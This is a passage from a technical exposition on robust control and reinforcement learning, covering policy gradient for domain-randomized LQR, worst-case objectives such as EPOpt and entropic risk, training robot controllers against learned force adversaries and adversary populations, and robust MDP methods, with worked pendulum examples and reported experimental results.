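For a walking robot, nobody knows the best achievable average return, so it is hard to tell how much a fixed list costs. *Linear-quadratic control* is a simpler setting in which the performance of a controller on a given system has an exact formula. The state $x_t$ evolves as

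$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the policy is a gain matrix, $u_t = K x_t$. Instead of a return to maximize, there is a cost to minimize, the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for deviation and effort. A model $\theta$ is one pair $(A, B)$, and $C(K, \theta)$ denotes the cost of controller $K$ on it.

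Domain randomization seeks the $K$ that minimizes the expected cost over a distribution of models. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) draw $M$ systems once and minimize the sample average instead:

$$C_M(K) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C(K, \theta_i).$$

At each step they compute the exact gradient on every sampled system, average the gradients and adjust $K$.

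Gradient descent must start from a controller that stabilizes every system in the sample. If $K$ fails to stabilize even one, that system's state grows without limit and its cost is infinite. The average is then infinite too, and gradient descent has no finite cost to reduce. For example, the earlier pendulum controller with a gain of 11 could not be the starting point for a sample that contains the longest arm. Average return in a robot simulator is less strict, because a fall only lowers the score and good results on other copies can compensate.

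Fujinami and colleagues also give a way to find a controller that stabilizes all $M$ systems. They multiply every $A$ and $B$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ small enough that the systems are stable without control, and improve the controller on these scaled systems by gradient descent. They then raise $\gamma$ until the cost has grown by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, run gradient descent again, and repeat both steps until $\gamma = 1$, which restores the original systems.

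Even from a good start, gradient descent might stop at a controller that is not the best one. This cannot happen with a single system, because Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that a controller with a nearly zero gradient has a nearly optimal cost. With several systems, gradients that point in opposite directions can cancel at a poor controller. Fujinami and colleagues rule this out when the systems are sufficiently similar. Their condition is that the combined matrices $[A \; B]$ of any two systems differ by at most

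$$\frac{1}{5 \times 10^5 \; \tau_B \; \mathrm{tr}(P)^{11/2}},$$

where $\tau_B$ is the largest norm of any $B$ (or 1, if that is larger) and $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ is the lowest cost that any controller achieves on the system.

This condition is very strict. With the scaling used by Fujinami and colleagues, a system with two state variables has $\mathrm{tr}(P) \ge 2$, so the permitted difference is below $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. In their pendulum experiment, mass and length each range from 0.75 to 1.25, and a single entry of $A$ varies by 0.053, more than a million times the limit. Gradient descent still converged, and they report no failures caused by dissimilar systems, except where no single controller could stabilize them all. The proof explains why the method can work, but it doesn't cover the ranges engineers use.

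### Redrawing the systems at every step

The best controller for $M$ sampled systems is generally not the best one for the whole distribution. More gradient steps cannot close this gap, because they only bring the controller closer to the optimum for the sample. Fujinami and colleagues bound the excess cost by a quantity that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving the bound requires four times as many systems. They also tried drawing one new system at every gradient step. This method reached about the same cost as a fixed sample of 500 systems, but they had no proof that it would converge.

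Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) supply such a proof in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, for a method that draws $M$ new systems at every step. The average gradient on a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true expected cost, so its errors are not consistently biased toward one particular set of systems. If the sample is large enough and the steps are small enough, the controller comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the global optimum with a given probability, and the designer can choose both the distance and the probability. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a larger sample at each step. The theorem guarantees no further progress once the controller is within $\varepsilon$, so it does not establish convergence to the exact optimum. It also requires a starting controller that stabilizes every system in the set,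 and a similarity condition much like the earlier one.

The experiment used a linearized cart-pole with a pole length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. One version drew eight systems at the start and kept them, while the other drew eight new systems at each step. Both ran for 10,000 steps, so the second version used 80,000 systems in all. Over 1,000 trials, the redrawn version found controllers with lower expected cost, estimated on 100,000 systems, and its results varied less from trial to trial. It took 22 per cent longer, averaging 40.5 seconds against 33.1 seconds for the fixed version.

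A sample of only eight systems favours redrawing. By the $1/\sqrt{M}$ rule, the bound on the gap for a fixed list of 8,192 systems would be 32 times smaller than for eight. The result is a good reason to redraw models when doing so adds little overhead, but it does not show that drawing masses only once, at simulator start-up, does much harm.

Another proof uses the finiteness of the sample. In *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026) replace gradient steps with larger updates, which may overshoot and destabilize one of the systems. They show that each system remains stable below some positive step length, and they take the smallest of these lengths, which is positive because there are finitely many. With infinitely many systems, the lengths could shrink towards zero, leaving no step that is safe for all of them. Finiteness is convenient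 but not essential, since a continuity argument gives a common safe step for any closed and bounded set of systems that the current controller stabilizes.

These results concern controllers that react only to the current state. A controller with memory could use past observations to identify the system it is controlling.

### From the average towards the worst case

All the methods above optimize an average, so a policy may do badly on a few models if it does better on the rest. In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced Ensemble Policy Optimization (EPOpt), an early step towards optimizing for the worst case. EPOpt draws a batch of models at random, runs an episode on each, and updates the policy using only the fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes with the lowest returns, such as the lowest tenth. With $\epsilon = 1$, this is ordinary domain randomization. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the objective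 approaches the worst case.

Even a moderate $\epsilon$ can change which policy ranks higher. In the earlier table of invented returns, the gentle policy has the higher average over all three arms, but if we drop each policy's best result, the stiff policy averages 67.5 and the gentle one 65.

EPOpt ignores the discarded episodes entirely. Fujinami and colleagues test a smoother alternative, the *entropic risk*, which replaces the expected cost with

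$$\frac{1}{t} \log \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\exp(t \, C(K, \theta))\right].$$

Its gradient weights each system in proportion to $\exp(t\,C)$, so systems with a higher cost $C$ count for more. If the costs are the gentle policy's shortfalls from 100, which are 10, 5 and 60, the longest arm, with a cost of 60, receives 46 per cent of the weight at $t = 0.01$ and 87 per cent at $t = 0.05$. The objective approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero and the worst case as $t$ grows. Their experiment with $t = 1$ converged, though they have not proved convergence for this objective.

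A drawback of training on only the worst model in each batch is that the lowest return in a random batch is a poor estimate of the true minimum. If expected returns could be measured exactly, this estimate would usually be too high, because a random batch seldom contains the worst model in the uncertainty set. It could never be too low, because every model in the batch belongs to that set.

Suppose the gentle policy's return falls linearly from 95 at 1.0 metre to 40 at 1.2 metres. In a batch of eight lengths drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, the longest is on average 4.4 centimetres short of the maximum, so the batch minimum averages about 52, while the true minimum is 40. The batch minimum also has a standard deviation of about 11 points between batches, because it depends on a single draw. Averaging it over many batches would remove this noise but not the 12-point bias.

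With 8,192 lengths the bias almost disappears, but only because a single property varies. Suppose instead that four properties vary and that the policy does worst when all four are near the unfavourable ends of their ranges. A random model has a one in 10,000 chance of lying in the worst tenth of all four ranges, so a batch of 8,192 has a 56 per cent chance of containing such a model. With eight properties, the chance for the whole batch falls below one in 10,000.

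In practice, the algorithm uses the return of one episode in place of a model's expected return, which introduces an error in the opposite direction. An episode may go badly because of an awkward starting position or sensor noise. If 8,192 identical pendulums had normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest return would be about 19 points below their common expected return. EPOpt has a milder form of this problem, since its worst tenth of episodes includes unlucky ones as well as those from difficult models. Running several episodes on each model reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't make random draws any more likely to select the models where the policy fails.

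## Training against a learned adversary

Random draws seldom produce the conditions in which a policy fails, but a learned adversary is rewarded for producing them. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that many modelling errors act on a robot like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force on the foot opposing its motion. They considered it infeasible to list every property in which simulation and reality might differ. They hypothesized that a policy that withstands well-chosen forces will also cope with changed masses and friction.

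### Two policies with opposite rewards

At every time step, the controller (the policy that does the task) and the adversary observe the same state. The controller chooses its usual action, the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that when the controller receives a reward $r$, the adversary receives $-r$.

The designer decides where the adversary may push. In the five simulated tasks of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary pushed a cart-mounted pole at its centre, a swimmer at its middle, a one-legged hopper at its foot, a walker at both feet, and a cheetah at both feet and the torso. They note that an adversary in a simulator could also change friction or mass during an episode, but theirs only applied forces.

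The algorithm updates the controller for some iterations with the adversary held fixed, then updates the adversary with the controller held fixed, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the controller could learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. The limit on the adversary's force has a role similar to that of the fraction $\epsilon$ in EPOpt. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, and a higher limit concentrates training on worse outcomes. A very high limit makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

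*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested 50 controllers per task, each trained from a different random start with the simulator's standard mass and friction. When the torso mass or the friction changed, controllers trained against an adversary kept higher average rewards than those trained without one, and they also did better for most combinations of the two changes. (The swimmer was left out because mass and friction hardly affect it.) The adversarially trained controllers also did better against new adversaries trained to defeat them, and on four tasks they did better even with no disturbance. But the only baseline was training without an adversary, so these results don't show whether learned forces work better than random ones.

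The adversary's forces made physical sense. If the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. A push the other way would have done less damage, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

### The permitted forces as an uncertainty set

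The limit on the adversary's force defines an uncertainty set, even though nobody writes down its members. Suppose an adversary may add a torque $w$ of up to 1.2 newton-metres at the pivot of the nominal pendulum:

$$\ddot\theta = 9.8 \sin\theta + u + w.$$

Each rule for choosing $w$ from the state turns the pendulum into a different model. One such rule imitates the 1.2-metre arm, whose acceleration is $8.17\sin\theta + 0.694u$. The torque that makes up the difference is

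$$w = -1.63\sin\theta - 0.306u.$$

Against the earlier controller with a gain of 11, ignoring damping, this is a push of about 1.7 newton-metres per radian near upright, in the direction of the lean. At 36 degrees, where the long arm came to rest, the push is 1.16 newton-metres, which is still within the limit. The adversary can therefore reproduce the long arm's failure even though no list of models includes a long arm.

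This set is continuous because the torque can take any value up to the limit. It is also rectangular because the adversary can choose a separate torque for each state, so the set includes motions that no real arm could produce. But it excludes any arm so long that imitating it would take more torque than the limit allows.

Robust MPO finds the lowest estimate by checking every model on its list. Adversarial training has no list to check, so it searches for the worst case through gradient updates to the adversary. These updates may stop at a harmful force that is far from the most harmful one. Because a learned adversary is only one member of the uncertainty set, the controller's expected return against it cannot be lower than the worst-case return, but it can be much higher. A high return at the end of training may therefore mean that the controller is robust or that the adversary is weak.

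### How alternating updates can diverge

Even an adversary that always finds the worst force does not guarantee that training converges. Suppose the controller has a single parameter $x$, the adversary has a single parameter $y$, and the return is

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + \alpha x y.$$

The controller maximizes $f$ and the adversary minimizes it. For a given $x$, the most harmful choice is $y = -(\alpha/2)x$, which gives a worst-case return of $-(1 + \alpha^2/4)x^2$. The best controller is therefore $x = 0$ for every $\alpha$.

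Now suppose each player trains to completion while the other is held fixed. The adversary moves to $y = -(\alpha/2)x$, and the controller then moves to its best response, $x = (\alpha/2)y$. One full round replaces $x$ by $-(\alpha/2)^2 x$, so the error shrinks only if $\alpha$ is between $-2$ and 2. With $\alpha = 3$, each round multiplies $x$ by $-2.25$, even though both players respond optimally every time. Starting from $x = 1$, the controller moves to $-2.25$, then 5.06, then $-11.4$. Its worst-case return falls from $-3.25$ to $-16.5$ in the first round and to about $-83$ in the second.

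Limiting the adversary's strength stops the swings from growing but doesn't end them. If $y$ must stay between $-1$ and 1, the controller ends up alternating between 1.5 and $-1.5$ forever. Just after each controller update, its return is 3.25 against the current adversary but $-5.75$ in the worst case. Someone who looked only at the return against the current adversary would think that training had gone well.

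Smaller controller steps fix the problem in this example. If the adversary responds fully, so that $y = -1.5x$, the controller's gradient is $-2x + 3y = -6.5x$. Moving the controller by a tenth of this gradient multiplies $x$ by 0.35 each round, so the controller approaches zero. If both players take such small steps at the same time, they also converge, though more slowly.

### A linear system that training destabilizes

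Actual control problems can fail in the same way. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the alternating scheme on linear systems with quadratic costs. A disturbance $w_t$ enters the system as

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t,$$

with $u_t = -Kx_t$ for the controller and $w_t = -Lx_t$ for the adversary. The controller minimizes, and the adversary maximizes, the sum over time of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t$. The last term charges the adversary for its force, in place of a fixed limit. The algorithm received exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain what went wrong.

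In their one-dimensional example, each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. The system is stable if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1. For a starting state of 1, the total cost is then

$$C(K, L) = \frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1 - (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)^2},$$

and the solution of the game is $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$.

Suppose training starts with $K = -4.6$ and no adversary. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. The adversary then trains against this fixed controller and increases $L$. As $L$ approaches 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, while the numerator is still about 9.5. The cost grows without limit, so the adversary has no best response. In the experiment, $L$ moved straight into the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

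Starting from a more cautious gain, $K = -6.6$, avoids this failure but leads to another. The adversary now has a best response, $L = -2.56$, and its training converges. The controller then trains against this fixed adversary, whose force penalty is subtracted from the controller's cost. A larger state makes the adversary use more force and so increases the penalty, which means the controller can lower its net cost by letting the state grow. Its gain rises towards $-2.92$, where the factor reaches 1 and the system loses stability.

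Zhang, Hu and Başar repair both the starting point and the schedule. The starting controller has to keep the system stable against the worst adversary, not just without one. They express this condition through the *H-infinity norm*, a measure from robust control of how strongly a system can amplify a disturbance. In the example, the condition is

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,(1 - |2.7 + 0.45K|)} < 1.$$

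The left side is 1.33 for $K = -4.6$ and 0.95 for $K = -6.6$. If a stable controller fails the test, the designer can first use gradient descent to lower the norm until the controller passes.

In the repaired schedule, the adversary trains to its best response before every controller step, and the controller step must be small. With a suitable start, they prove that every controller along the way passes the test and that the controllers converge to the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps. Simpler schedules often worked too. Once gradient descent had repaired the start at $K = -4.6$, alternating single steps between the two players was enough. But some schedules with several adversary steps per round failed even from a good start.

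The proof covers linear systems with quadratic costs. For a walking robot, nobody can compute the adversary's exact best response or check an equally simple condition on the starting policy. The practical advice that carries over is to start with a controller that already tolerates disturbances and to change it slowly compared with the adversary.

### From one adversary to a population

A controller can also exploit a single adversary's predictability. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean into it and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction.

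Suppose the pendulum's adversary always pushes right with 1 newton-metre, and the controller learns $u = -20\theta - 1$, which cancels the push exactly. Without the adversary, the arm leans 5.6 degrees to the left. If the same push comes from the other side, the arm leans 11.2 degrees, which exceeds the ten-degree limit and earns no reward. With the plain controller $u = -20\theta$, the arm never leans more than 5.6 degrees under a steady 1 newton-metre push from either side. The plain controller has the better worst case, but training against the one adversary favours the controller with the offset.

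The remedy is to train several adversaries from different random initializations and pick one at random for each episode. If the controller adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. Training thus uses a finite set again, but it is a set of adversaries that keep learning instead of a set of models.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on three MuJoCo robots, with ten training runs per method. They let each adversary add motor commands of up to a quarter of the controller's range to the controller's own. They then measured robustness by testing each controller against adversaries from other runs. Controllers trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but far worse against the others, although all the adversaries had the same limit on their commands. Controllers trained with three adversaries remained robust against those from other runs.

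They also tested the controllers on altered robots. The table gives average returns on eight combinations of high and low friction on different body parts, none of which appeared in training.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
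| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary helped on the hopper and the ant in these tests. In a second set of tests, which varied the torso mass and the overall friction, a single adversary changed the average return by $-7.4$, $-1.2$ and $+0.2$ per cent on the three robots. Three adversaries raised the hopper's return by 73 per cent on that set. The number of adversaries made almost no difference on the ant, so the evidence for using a population of adversaries comes mainly from the other two robots.

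Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the ant but worst on the half-cheetah, where its policy trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times the normal value. The policy learned to do well at low friction by sacrificing performance at other friction levels. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on that robot.

On the hopper, the test return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then tended to decline as more were added. The total amount of training data was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population got less training. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the controller then learns to beat undertrained adversaries, but they did not isolate the cause.

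### The adversarial herd

Averaging over a population of adversaries gives the weakest as much weight as the strongest. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the controller on its average return against the $k$ most damaging of $m$ adversaries. With $k = 1$ this is the worst case over all $m$, and with $k = m$ it is the plain average used by Vinitsky and colleagues. An intermediate $k$ keeps one extreme and perhaps unrealistic adversary from dominating training. In each round, the algorithm estimates the controller's return against every adversary and updates only the $k$ most damaging. It then ranks the adversaries again and updates the controller.

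Two theorems describe how well a fixed, finite herd approximates the full continuous set of adversaries. The first defines the distance between two adversaries as the largest difference between the returns that any one controller gets against them, and assumes this distance is at most a finite $r_{\max}$. Suppose a herd is built by adding adversaries that are more than $\epsilon$ away from all earlier members, until no such adversary remains. Every permitted adversary is then within $\epsilon$ of a member, so for every controller, the minimum return over the herd is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum over the full set.

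The theorem by Dong and colleagues gives a lower bound on the size of the herd of adversaries, so it doesn't support their conclusion that about $r_{\max}/\epsilon$ adversaries are enough. Suppose the choice of adversary could set the returns of three controllers independently, each anywhere from 0 to 100. A herd accurate to within 10 points would then need at least $5^3 = 125$ members, compared with the $r_{\max}/\epsilon = 10$ they suggest, and the number would grow exponentially with the number of such controllers.

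The second theorem draws the herd at random and considers one fixed controller. It assumes that the return changes by at most $L_\phi$ per unit of distance between adversaries, and that a random draw lands within any small distance $d$ of the worst adversary with probability at least $L_\sigma d$. The herd's minimum is then within $\epsilon$ of the true one with probability $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - \frac{L_\sigma}{L_\phi}\epsilon\right)}.$$

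If $L_\sigma\epsilon/L_\phi$ is 0.01, 299 adversaries are needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. The assumption about random draws is very hard to satisfy for neural networks, because with $n$ parameters and evenly spread draws, halving the distance divides the probability of a draw landing within it by $2^n$ rather than by 2.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't build either herd in practice. It is intractable to check how far apart two adversaries are, and hard to draw samples near an unknown worst one. Their algorithm therefore trains its adversaries, while the theorems are about fixed ones, so the evidence for it is experimental. After training, they held each controller fixed and trained ten new adversaries against it. The normalized returns under this attack were:

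| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| One adversary | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Population, plain average | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Herd, worst $k$ | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The herd has a clear lead on all three robots, though its results varied considerably, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.23. Vinitsky and colleagues had conjectured that Pinto and colleagues got good results from a single adversary because they chose by hand where it could push. But when Dong and colleagues used forces of that kind, a single adversary still made little difference on two of the three robots.

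### Adversaries with a budget

Recent methods put more effort into limiting the adversary. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) reward the adversary for the ratio of the controller's accumulated cost to its own accumulated squared force. Making every force 1 per cent larger raises the squared force by about 2 per cent, so it increases the reward only if the cost rises by more than that. The controller is still trained only to lower its cost. The ratio resembles the H-infinity norm but has no formal guarantee.

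They trained controllers for a double pendulum on a cart against an adversary that applied forces of up to 5 units, then replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. The table gives average costs over 20 training runs, where lower is better.

| Constant force | Ratio method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (unregulated adversary) |
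| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (unregulated adversary) |

The ratio method's controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes at a force of 4, compared with at least 54 per cent for methods trained without random forces. At a force of 6, which is beyond the training limit, they fell in 78 per cent, and their cost advantage was barely statistically significant. The tests also used a constant force, which is easier to handle than a newly trained adversary.

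The column for other methods helps answer a question the 2017 tests left open, which is whether a learned adversary is better than random noise. At forces up to 2, training with random forces gave lower costs than training with an unregulated adversary, so a learned adversary is not automatically better. The ratio method beat both, but it also updated its two policies together, while the unregulated version alternated in blocks of ten episodes. The update schedule can matter a lot, so it may explain part of the ratio method's advantage over the unregulated version.

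The ratio method lost its advantage on a single pendulum. With no force, its cost was 1.91, against 0.59 for the unregulated adversary and 0.61 for training without an adversary. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 2.5, the costs were 34.1, 28.5 and 28.8 respectively. Lee and Lee suggest that the method helps most where an unregulated adversary would damage training most.

Training can also limit how often the adversary acts. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary that disturbs what a Unitree G1 humanoid observes and the commands it sends to its motors. At each step, the adversary chooses whether to attack, and it receives a fixed penalty for each attack. They argue that constant attacks would teach the robot to move too cautiously, while rare ones expose the moments when it is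 weak. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary has its own reward for making the robot fail. Training alternates between the adversary and the motion policy, starting from a policy that already works. They report better walking on difficult terrain and better tracking of whole-body movements on the real robot.

### Adversaries that change the dynamics

An adversary can alter the critic's target instead of applying forces. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, a network sets how strongly the soft minimum in that target favours low-value next states. It outputs a number $\eta$ for the current state, and the algorithm weights each sampled next state $s'$ in proportion to $\exp(-\eta V(s'))$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate. A penalty discourages the weighted distribution from straying too far from the original one.

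The method draws its samples from a finite ensemble of simulators. It also shifts weight towards the simulators with low estimates, using exponential weights like those of the entropic risk. The paper criticises methods that search a set of candidate models because the worst model may lie between the candidates. This objection partly applies to its own ensemble, since reweighting can't produce a next state that none of the simulators produced. The paper proves that the error from a finite ensemble shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ simulators.

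In its hardest test, a simulated quadrotor carried a load on a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kilograms and cables of up to 0.5 metres, and the test doubled both maximums and the range of random disturbances. The new method had an average tracking error of 9.4 centimetres and no crashes. Training against a force adversary gave an error of 15.2 centimetres and crashes in 25 per cent of flights. Domain randomization gave an error of 14.6 centimetres and crashes in 12 per cent. The errors count only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were.

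*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) replaces the simulator during policy training with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model learns from episodes in the training environment and generates whole trajectories of states, actions and rewards. At each denoising step, the algorithm nudges the trajectory towards a lower predicted return, and the controller trains on the resulting trajectories.

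The uncertainty set in this method limits how much the adversary can change the probabilities of trajectories. The method aims to sample from the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, and the theory caps the adversary's nudges so that they make no trajectory more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make a rare stumble up to ten times as common. The set is continuous, and the designer doesn't have to name any physical parameters.

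After training on standard physics, the method had an average return of 4,358 on the walker, compared with 3,489 for the same diffusion approach without an adversary and 2,385 for domain randomization. On the hopper, it scored 3,280, slightly below the 3,347 of the version without an adversary. It performed better than the other methods in most tests with changed mass, friction or gravity, but its returns fell in some environments when the changes were extreme. Foffano and colleagues suggest that the model generates trajectories that are difficult but still plausible under the training physics, so it seldom generates the ones that matter when the physics is very different.

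## Why the worst-case step calls for a finite set, and which infinite sets escape

Robust MPO checks every model on its list, whereas a learned adversary may miss the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues observe that methods that compute a worst case at every critic update typically assume finitely many states and actions, finitely many models, or both. A finite list of models simplifies several parts of the computation, but some infinite sets have the same advantages.

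### Enumeration and search

With $K$ models, the algorithm finds the minimum by comparing $K$ critic estimates, however irregularly they vary from model to model. With a continuous range of lengths, it has to minimize a function of length for every transition in the batch, and with a neural-network critic this function need not be convex. Suppose the estimate for the next state has a local minimum of 69.8 at a length of 0.85 metres, rises to 70.2 at 1 metre, and falls to a lower minimum of 69.5 at 1.17 metres. Gradient descent from 0.9 metres stops at 0.85 metres and misses the lower minimum. Tanabe and colleagues expect several such local minima, and warn that a policy trained against one of them may become robust to similar parameter values but do badly elsewhere.

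The result of an incomplete search can be too high but never too low, like a return measured against a learned adversary. In this example it is 0.3 too high, and the same error at every step would add almost 30 points to the computed return. The guarantee would then be lost, because a real system in the uncertainty set could do worse than the computed worst case. Enumeration removes this search error but not the critic's own errors, so the minimum over a finite list may still be too high if the critic overestimates the long arm.

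An inexact search can suffice if its error has a known limit. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (Wang, Ho and Petrik, 2023) uses two nested loops. The inner loop searches an infinite set of transition probabilities until it is within a chosen tolerance of the worst case, and the outer loop then takes one gradient step on the policy. Inner errors can make the outer loop oscillate, so the tolerance at each policy step must be at most $\gamma$ times the previous one. On this schedule, the method comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case performance in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error may take 16 times as many steps.

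The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, but the set of models can be any closed and bounded set for which the inner search succeeds. Efficient searches exist for many rectangular sets, but the search can be NP-hard when the worst cases at different states are linked.

The algorithm must also be able to get a next state from any model in the set, because it uses that state to compute the target. If every model is a separate program, perhaps fitted to data from one particular machine, the set has to be finite. But a pendulum simulator that takes the length as an input can compute the next state for any length between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. The set can then be continuous, and the only remaining difficulty is searching it for the worst case.

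### One weight per model

With a finite list, an adversary can also keep a running record of how badly past policies did on each model. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, turn such a record into a training method with a guarantee. They assume that each model $k$ assigns every policy $\pi$ a loss $L_k(\pi)$ between 0 and 1. For the pendulum, this could be the shortfall from a return of 100, divided by 100. In round $t$, the adversary gives model $k$ a weight proportional to

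$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_{s<t} L_k(\pi_s)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and the learner trains a policy $\pi_t$ to minimize the weighted average loss. This is domain randomization with a distribution that shifts towards the models on which earlier policies did badly.

The adversary's *regret* is the extra loss per round that it would have caused by putting all its weight on the single worst model from the start. To bound it, let $W$ be the sum of the exponentials above. It starts at $K$ and ends no lower than $\exp(\eta \times \text{total loss on the worst model})$. If the weighted average loss in round $t$ is $\ell_t$, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that $W$ grows in that round by a factor of at most $\exp(\eta \ell_t + \eta^2/8)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

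$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L_k(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t + \frac{\ln K}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

With $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$. After 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most 0.023 for 3 models and 0.059 for 1,000 models, or 2.3 and 5.9 points of return. A list 333 times as long raises the bound only 2.5 times, although each round still requires a loss estimate for every model. For an infinite list, the bound is infinite.

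Chen and colleagues state twice this bound for a quarter of this step size. They tested the method on networks that recognize handwritten digits, using four versions of each image in place of the models. When the versions differed in their backgrounds, equal weights led to a worst-case loss of 2.06 after 50 rounds. Adaptive weights reduced it to 1.38 or 1.31, depending on how the researchers fed the versions to the network. A step size almost five times as large gave even lower losses, which fits the sharper analysis.

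Because the regret bound doesn't limit the learner's own loss, Chen and colleagues also assume that in every round the learner finds a policy whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. Let $\tau$ be the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves. A policy that achieves it has a loss of at most $\tau$ on every model, so the lowest weighted loss is never above $\tau$, and the learner's is never above $\alpha\tau$. The average loss over 1,000 rounds on the worst of three models is therefore at most $\alpha\tau + 0.023$.

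For a neural-network policy trained by PPO, nobody knows $\alpha$. The theorem shows how to turn good average-case training into good worst-case training, but it assumes that good average-case training is already available. The rounds are also slow. If each took the 11 minutes that the Go2's walking policy needed, 1,000 rounds would take more than seven days, though starting each round from the previous policy should shorten this.

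The guarantee applies to a mixture of all $T$ policies, from which the user draws one at random for each episode. To see why, suppose the learner can produce only two policies. One returns 90 on a short arm and 40 on a long arm, and the other does the reverse. Whenever the weights shift toward one arm, the learner switches to the policy that suits it, and the weights then shift back. Each policy has a worst-case return of 40, but an equal mixture has an expected return of 65 on either arm. In any single episode, the robot still gets 90 or 40.

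Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single solution with nearly the same worst-case guarantee can be NP-hard, even if the learner solves every weighted problem exactly. In digit recognition they can average the networks' predictions, because the loss is convex in the prediction. Averaging two policies' actions has no such guarantee. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged action may lead straight into it.

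The method also works for some infinite sets. The adversary uses gradient steps to adjust a parameter $w$ within a bounded convex set, instead of adjusting the weights. If the loss is concave in $w$ and changes by at most 1 per unit of $w$, the regret is at most $R\sqrt{2/T}$, where $R$ is the largest norm of $w$ in the set. This bound doesn't depend on the number of models, because concavity ensures that the gradient steps can't get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

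Physical parameters often violate this condition. The gentle policy's losses in the earlier table are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60 at lengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres. A loss concave in length would be at least 0.35 at 1.0 metre, the average of the other two losses.

### Balls around the nominal model

For some other infinite sets, the minimum over the set has a formula, so there is no need to search through models. The designer starts with the nominal distribution $p$ of next states for a given state and action, and allows every distribution $q$ within some distance $\delta$ of it. The formula depends on how distance is measured.

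*Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $q$. The worst $q$ moves $\delta$ of probability from the best next states to the worst one. Suppose the next states have values 40, 70 and 100 and nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for an average of 73. With $\delta = 0.1$, moving 0.1 of probability from the state worth 100 to the state worth 40 lowers the average to 67.

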